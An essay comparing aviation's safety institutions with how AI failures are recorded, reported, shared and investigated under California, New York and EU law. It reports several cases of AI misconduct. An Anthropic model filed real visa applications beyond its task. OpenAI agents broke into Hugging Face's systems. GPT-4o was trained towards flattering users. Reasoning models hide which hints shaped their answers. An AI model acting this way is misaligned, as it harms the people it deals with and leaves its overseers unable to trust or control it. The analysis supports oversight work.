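Aviation and AI differ less in asymmetry. An airliner crash can kill everyone aboard and people on the ground, and the 737 MAX showed that one design fault can endanger a whole fleet. But regulators could ground that fleet because they knew who was flying it and where. A developer can similarly withdraw a model from its own servers, but once it has published the model's files, nobody can recall every copy.

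Autonomous systems are hard to certify even within aviation. Regulators traditionally certify aircraft software by checking it against a detailed specification, which does not work well for systems that learn from data. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) finds that traditional certification is inadequate for AI because AI is opaque and unpredictable, and that standards bodies have mostly worked on less critical uses, such as route planning and predictive maintenance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that aviation certifiers acknowledge that their frameworks do not work for AI systems. It proposes applying aviation's standards of completeness to the documents that specify how an AI should behave, because those documents are fixed and people can check them.

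Investigators may also struggle to explain what an AI system did. After Flight 514 crashed, crash investigators could listen to the captain discussing the chart. *Will there be warning shots?* claims that nobody can do a detailed failure analysis of an AI's mind, because developers grow these systems rather than craft them. This understates what investigators can do. A developer that has kept the model and the inputs can repeat a failure thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which no crash investigator can do with a wrecked aircraft. The developer may find out what triggers the failure without learning why the model responds that way.

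In a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, Suleyman writes that AI will always be much harder to contain than "a constrained, single-task technology, stuck in a tiny niche with few dependencies." That description fits airliners fairly well. They perform one task and change slowly, although they are hardly a tiny niche and they depend on airports, controllers and weather forecasts.

The book's case that AI is different weakens its analogy by giving good reasons to doubt that AI would become as safe as flying if developers copied the airlines' habits. Suleyman's recommendation can still be right, because it requires only that developers who share failures do better than those who hide them. Hyper-evolution makes sharing failures quickly more valuable, since a lesson that arrives after a year may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

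### Attackers

Publishing the details of some AI failures is dangerous because attackers can reuse the method. In computer security, the usual practice is to fix a flaw before publishing the details, which works best when one maker can repair it. AI developers often train their models in similar ways, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat another's. A developer that fixes its own model and then publishes could expose its rivals to attack, unless it warns them privately first. If a model's files are already public, no fix will reach every copy.

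*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that privacy laws and security worries may restrict the full details of an incident to a few people, so outsiders can't check the analysis or learn much from it. Uncertainty about liability also gives companies a reason to write less down. The paper suggests confidential reporting channels, with partial public releases or regular summaries of trends.

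This resembles the way NASA handles pilots' reports, but the problem is harder for AI. NASA can remove a pilot's name without losing the lesson. In a report on an attack, the dangerous part may be the method, which other developers need to know. They would have to receive it privately, and the public would get a less detailed account.

Raja is right that terrorists won't obey a reporting rule, but the rule can still be useful because it applies to developers, who may notice that someone has misused their system and can warn others. The rule doesn't help when the attacker runs an open model on a private computer, where no developer is watching.

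### What researchers would take from aviation

Research on the aviation analogy is more favorable than most of the objections above suggest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys work that draws on nuclear power, aviation and other regulated industries, and describes the research on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. Some of that research examines how incident reporting and investigation could apply to AI accidents and near misses.

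*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, is more guarded. It endorses the researcher Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union's rules on AI incidents would improve if they separated reporting from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation does. It also warns against letting one organisation play several roles. But it draws only partial lessons from aviation, finance and medicines. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* likewise calls the analogy imperfect but useful, and treats mandatory disclosure and information sharing as measures to test in a simulation.

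Higgins would copy the most from aviation. He proposes an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members decided early on that airlines would not compete over safety. Every AI product would have a button for reporting unsafe results to both the company and the shared body. AI companies have less reason than airlines did to agree not to compete over safety, because some of them use it to advertise their products.

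These researchers are generally more confident about borrowing aviation's institutions than its technical standards. Certification requires knowing in advance what a safe AI model looks like, while independent investigators and protected reports don't. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. This supports the lesson in Suleyman's book more than the one he drew in interviews, where he credited strict licensing. It is also a problem for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who according to Axios wants an agency like the FAA with the power to block unsafe models.

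## How AI failures are recorded and shared today

An airline records its flights, reports what goes wrong, cooperates with independent investigators, shares lessons with rivals and obeys a regulator that can order changes. As of late 2026, AI developers have versions of some of these practices. They keep logs, and laws in California and the European Union require them to report the worst incidents, but there is almost no independent investigation.

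### Recording

In April 2025, Murdick and Vogel proposed an AI flight recorder that would capture "important information when things go wrong", but they did not specify which information. For a chatbot, an investigator would need at least the exact version of the model, the developer's hidden instructions to it, the whole conversation and anything the system had stored about the user. The investigator would also need the settings that control randomness, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An agent is an AI system that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code, so its log would also need to include each action, its result and whether a person approved it, along with the agent's permissions.

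Storing all this is fairly easy, since most of it passes through the developer's servers. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a chatbot's log may contain a user's medical worries, whereas a cockpit recorder tapes a few people at work. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to keep conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds.

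The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to log events automatically. Their providers will have to keep the logs for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Even a complete log may show what a model did without showing why. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning resembles the cockpit conversation on Flight 514's recorder, but it may leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether models that used a hint said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Those models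 are now old, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's written reasoning fully explains its answer.

The cause may also lie in training, months before the conversation that went wrong. A useful recorder would therefore have to cover how the developer trained the model, which tests the model went through and who decided to release it.

### Reporting

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

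- Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
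- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), that period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two laws.

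The EU has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for high-risk systems. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed under the AI Act to carry systemic risk. For high-risk systems, a "serious incident" must directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is far lower than California's, since a single wrongful rejection by a hiring system could qualify if it broke discrimination law.

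| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
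| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities or the AI Office | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Both American states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The last date in the table is misleading. The Omnibus did not amend Article 73, but the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the reporting duty seems to cover almost nothing. Once those rules apply, companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

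In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation without adequate safeguards, and the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under SB 53, a break-in at another company counts only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the model was dangerously deceiving its own developer. By that standard, United Airlines would not have had to report its near-crash at Dulles in 1974, because the crew landed safely. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in.

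The US federal government has begun asking AI developers to report more. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

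The state laws also do little to spread the lessons from incidents. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California may pass a report to its legislature, its governor, state agencies or the federal government, and New York may pass one to other government bodies, but neither law provides for sending reports to other developers. Those developers will have to rely on anonymised, combined annual summaries, which California must produce from 2027 and New York from 2028. NASA could keep a pilot anonymous because there were thousands of others, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it describes.

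Neither state rewards companies for coming forward the way the FAA rewards pilots. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations, but neither gives immunity to developers that report promptly. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on serious incidents an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects those employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, but engineers with smaller concerns get much less protection.

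### A post-mortem in detail

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company published a short explanation and then, on 2 May, a full post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models towards answers that score well. The score combines several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

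An invented example shows how a small change can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the scores are:

honest = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody intended it and each signal looks reasonable by itself.

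OpenAI's automated tests had found nothing wrong with the update, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update. In its post-mortem, OpenAI called this "the wrong call". After users complained over the weekend, it changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

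Other developers could learn from this account that user ratings can reward flattery, that they should test for flattery before a launch, and that testers' doubts deserve weight even when the metrics look good. OpenAI said it would let such doubts block future launches and let some users try new versions early. But it did not publish how much weight it had given each signal, or estimate how many people had acted on bad advice. It also investigated itself, so outsiders had to trust its choice of what to examine.

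That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found some flattery in every model it examined from both companies except OpenAI's o3.

### Sharing among rivals and with the public

The Hugging Face break-in provides some of the best support for Suleyman's argument. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's failure became known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The other firms learned what to look for from one company's disclosure.

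A more regular channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum is AI's closest equivalent to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, but it is an industry body, whereas the aviation team includes the regulator. Outsiders can't see how much the Forum's members tell one another. An ordinary product failure such as the flattering update fits none of the agreement's categories well.

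MITRE, the contractor that pools flight data for American aviation, started a similar exchange for AI in October 2024. Organisations submit incidents, and MITRE removes the names before passing the data to other contributors. The exchange deals mainly with attacks on AI systems.

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) that AI had no collective memory of its failures, and he took aviation as a model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that uses software to collect news stories about AI harms. Both rely heavily on journalists, so failures that nobody reports on never appear, and news stories rarely include the model's version or the technical cause. The number of entries also rises when the press takes more interest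 in AI, so it is a poor measure of whether AI is becoming safer.

The reporting laws and the Forum concentrate on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that would also cover open models and the agents people build with them. They point to a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

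### Investigation and correction

No American agency has a general duty to investigate AI failures as the NTSB investigates crashes. California's emergency office must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 does not let it enter a laboratory, demand a model or order a repair. New York's office may go further, because it can write rules requiring more information after an incident, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California may also tighten its approach. CalMatters reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the plans after the summer's incidents, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

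The EU's AI Office has powers much closer to an aviation regulator's. For the systems it supervises, the Omnibus lets its officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and demand access to the system. The office can order a company to comply with the Act, charge it daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover, and restrict or recall a system.

But these powers exist to establish whether a company has broken the law. Annex 13 keeps that question out of crash investigations so that witnesses will talk. An engineer who answers the AI Office's questions knows the answers could lead to a fine. GovAI adds that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. The inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in were voluntary and limited. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions open.

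The NTSB itself has shown that an independent investigation can find out why an AI system failed. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's data showed that its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB also blamed the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, and Uber's weak safety management.

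That software recorded how it classified each object, so investigators could follow its mistakes step by step. A language model doesn't keep such a record, but investigators could still have examined OpenAI's flattering update in a similar way, by interviewing the testers and reading the launch records. Instead, OpenAI gave its own account of the testing and launch.

OpenAI restored the older model in about a day, but in the United States a correction like this usually depends on whether the company is willing to make it. Congress has given no agency a power over general-purpose models comparable to the FAA's power to ground an airliner.

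### Microsoft AI's own record

In March 2024, Suleyman took over Microsoft AI, whose products included the Copilot chatbot and the Bing search engine. That December, Microsoft updated the model behind Bing's image generator, and users complained that the pictures had become worse. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, had confirmed some of the problems and promised to restore the older version. Ribas added that the new version had scored slightly better on average in Microsoft's own tests.

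As in OpenAI's case, users noticed something that the company's tests had missed. Ribas announced the failure quickly and fairly frankly, but only in a few lines on social media. The failure concerned picture quality, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft AI would handle one that hurt people. Microsoft also publishes a yearly company-wide report on responsible AI, mainly about how it reviews and tests its products. Neither the posts nor the yearly report is a post-mortem of the kind Suleyman's book recommends.

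### Keeping safety out of competition

Airlines agree not to compete over safety, Higgins writes in The Conversation in October 2025. As an illustration, he asks when anyone last saw an airline advertise that it was safer than its rivals. He puts the risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million. He argues that AI companies mostly work on safety separately and wait for something to go wrong.

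Higgins's proposed report button would help with failures that users recognise, such as an invented fact or a dangerous instruction. It would have helped less with flattery, because many users enjoyed it. OpenAI already had buttons for rating answers, and those ratings helped cause the flattery. Higgins would also pool data from the AI systems themselves, which would matter more because analysts could look for problems that users don't see or don't mind.

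Commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle to sharing AI failures. An airline can explain why its crews were landing too fast without revealing anything about its fares or routes. An AI developer explaining a failure may have to describe its training methods, which account for much of its product's value. OpenAI explained the flattering update without revealing its exact methods, so useful disclosure is possible, but a company can always cite trade secrets as a reason to disclose less. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, provided they describe what they left out and why.

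Lawsuits are probably the harder problem. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven suits in California accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. A company that publishes its testers' doubts gives such plaintiffs useful evidence, and its lawyers will advise it to put less in writing. Airlines face lawsuits too, but the law keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages cases, and NASA conceals the names of people who report safety problems to it.

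Murdick and Vogel would give AI companies comparable protection through legal safe harbours and make it mandatory to report high-risk incidents. A broad safe harbour could let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting its mistakes. A narrower one would keep the report out of court but still let injured people sue and prove their case with other evidence, as the families of crash victims can.
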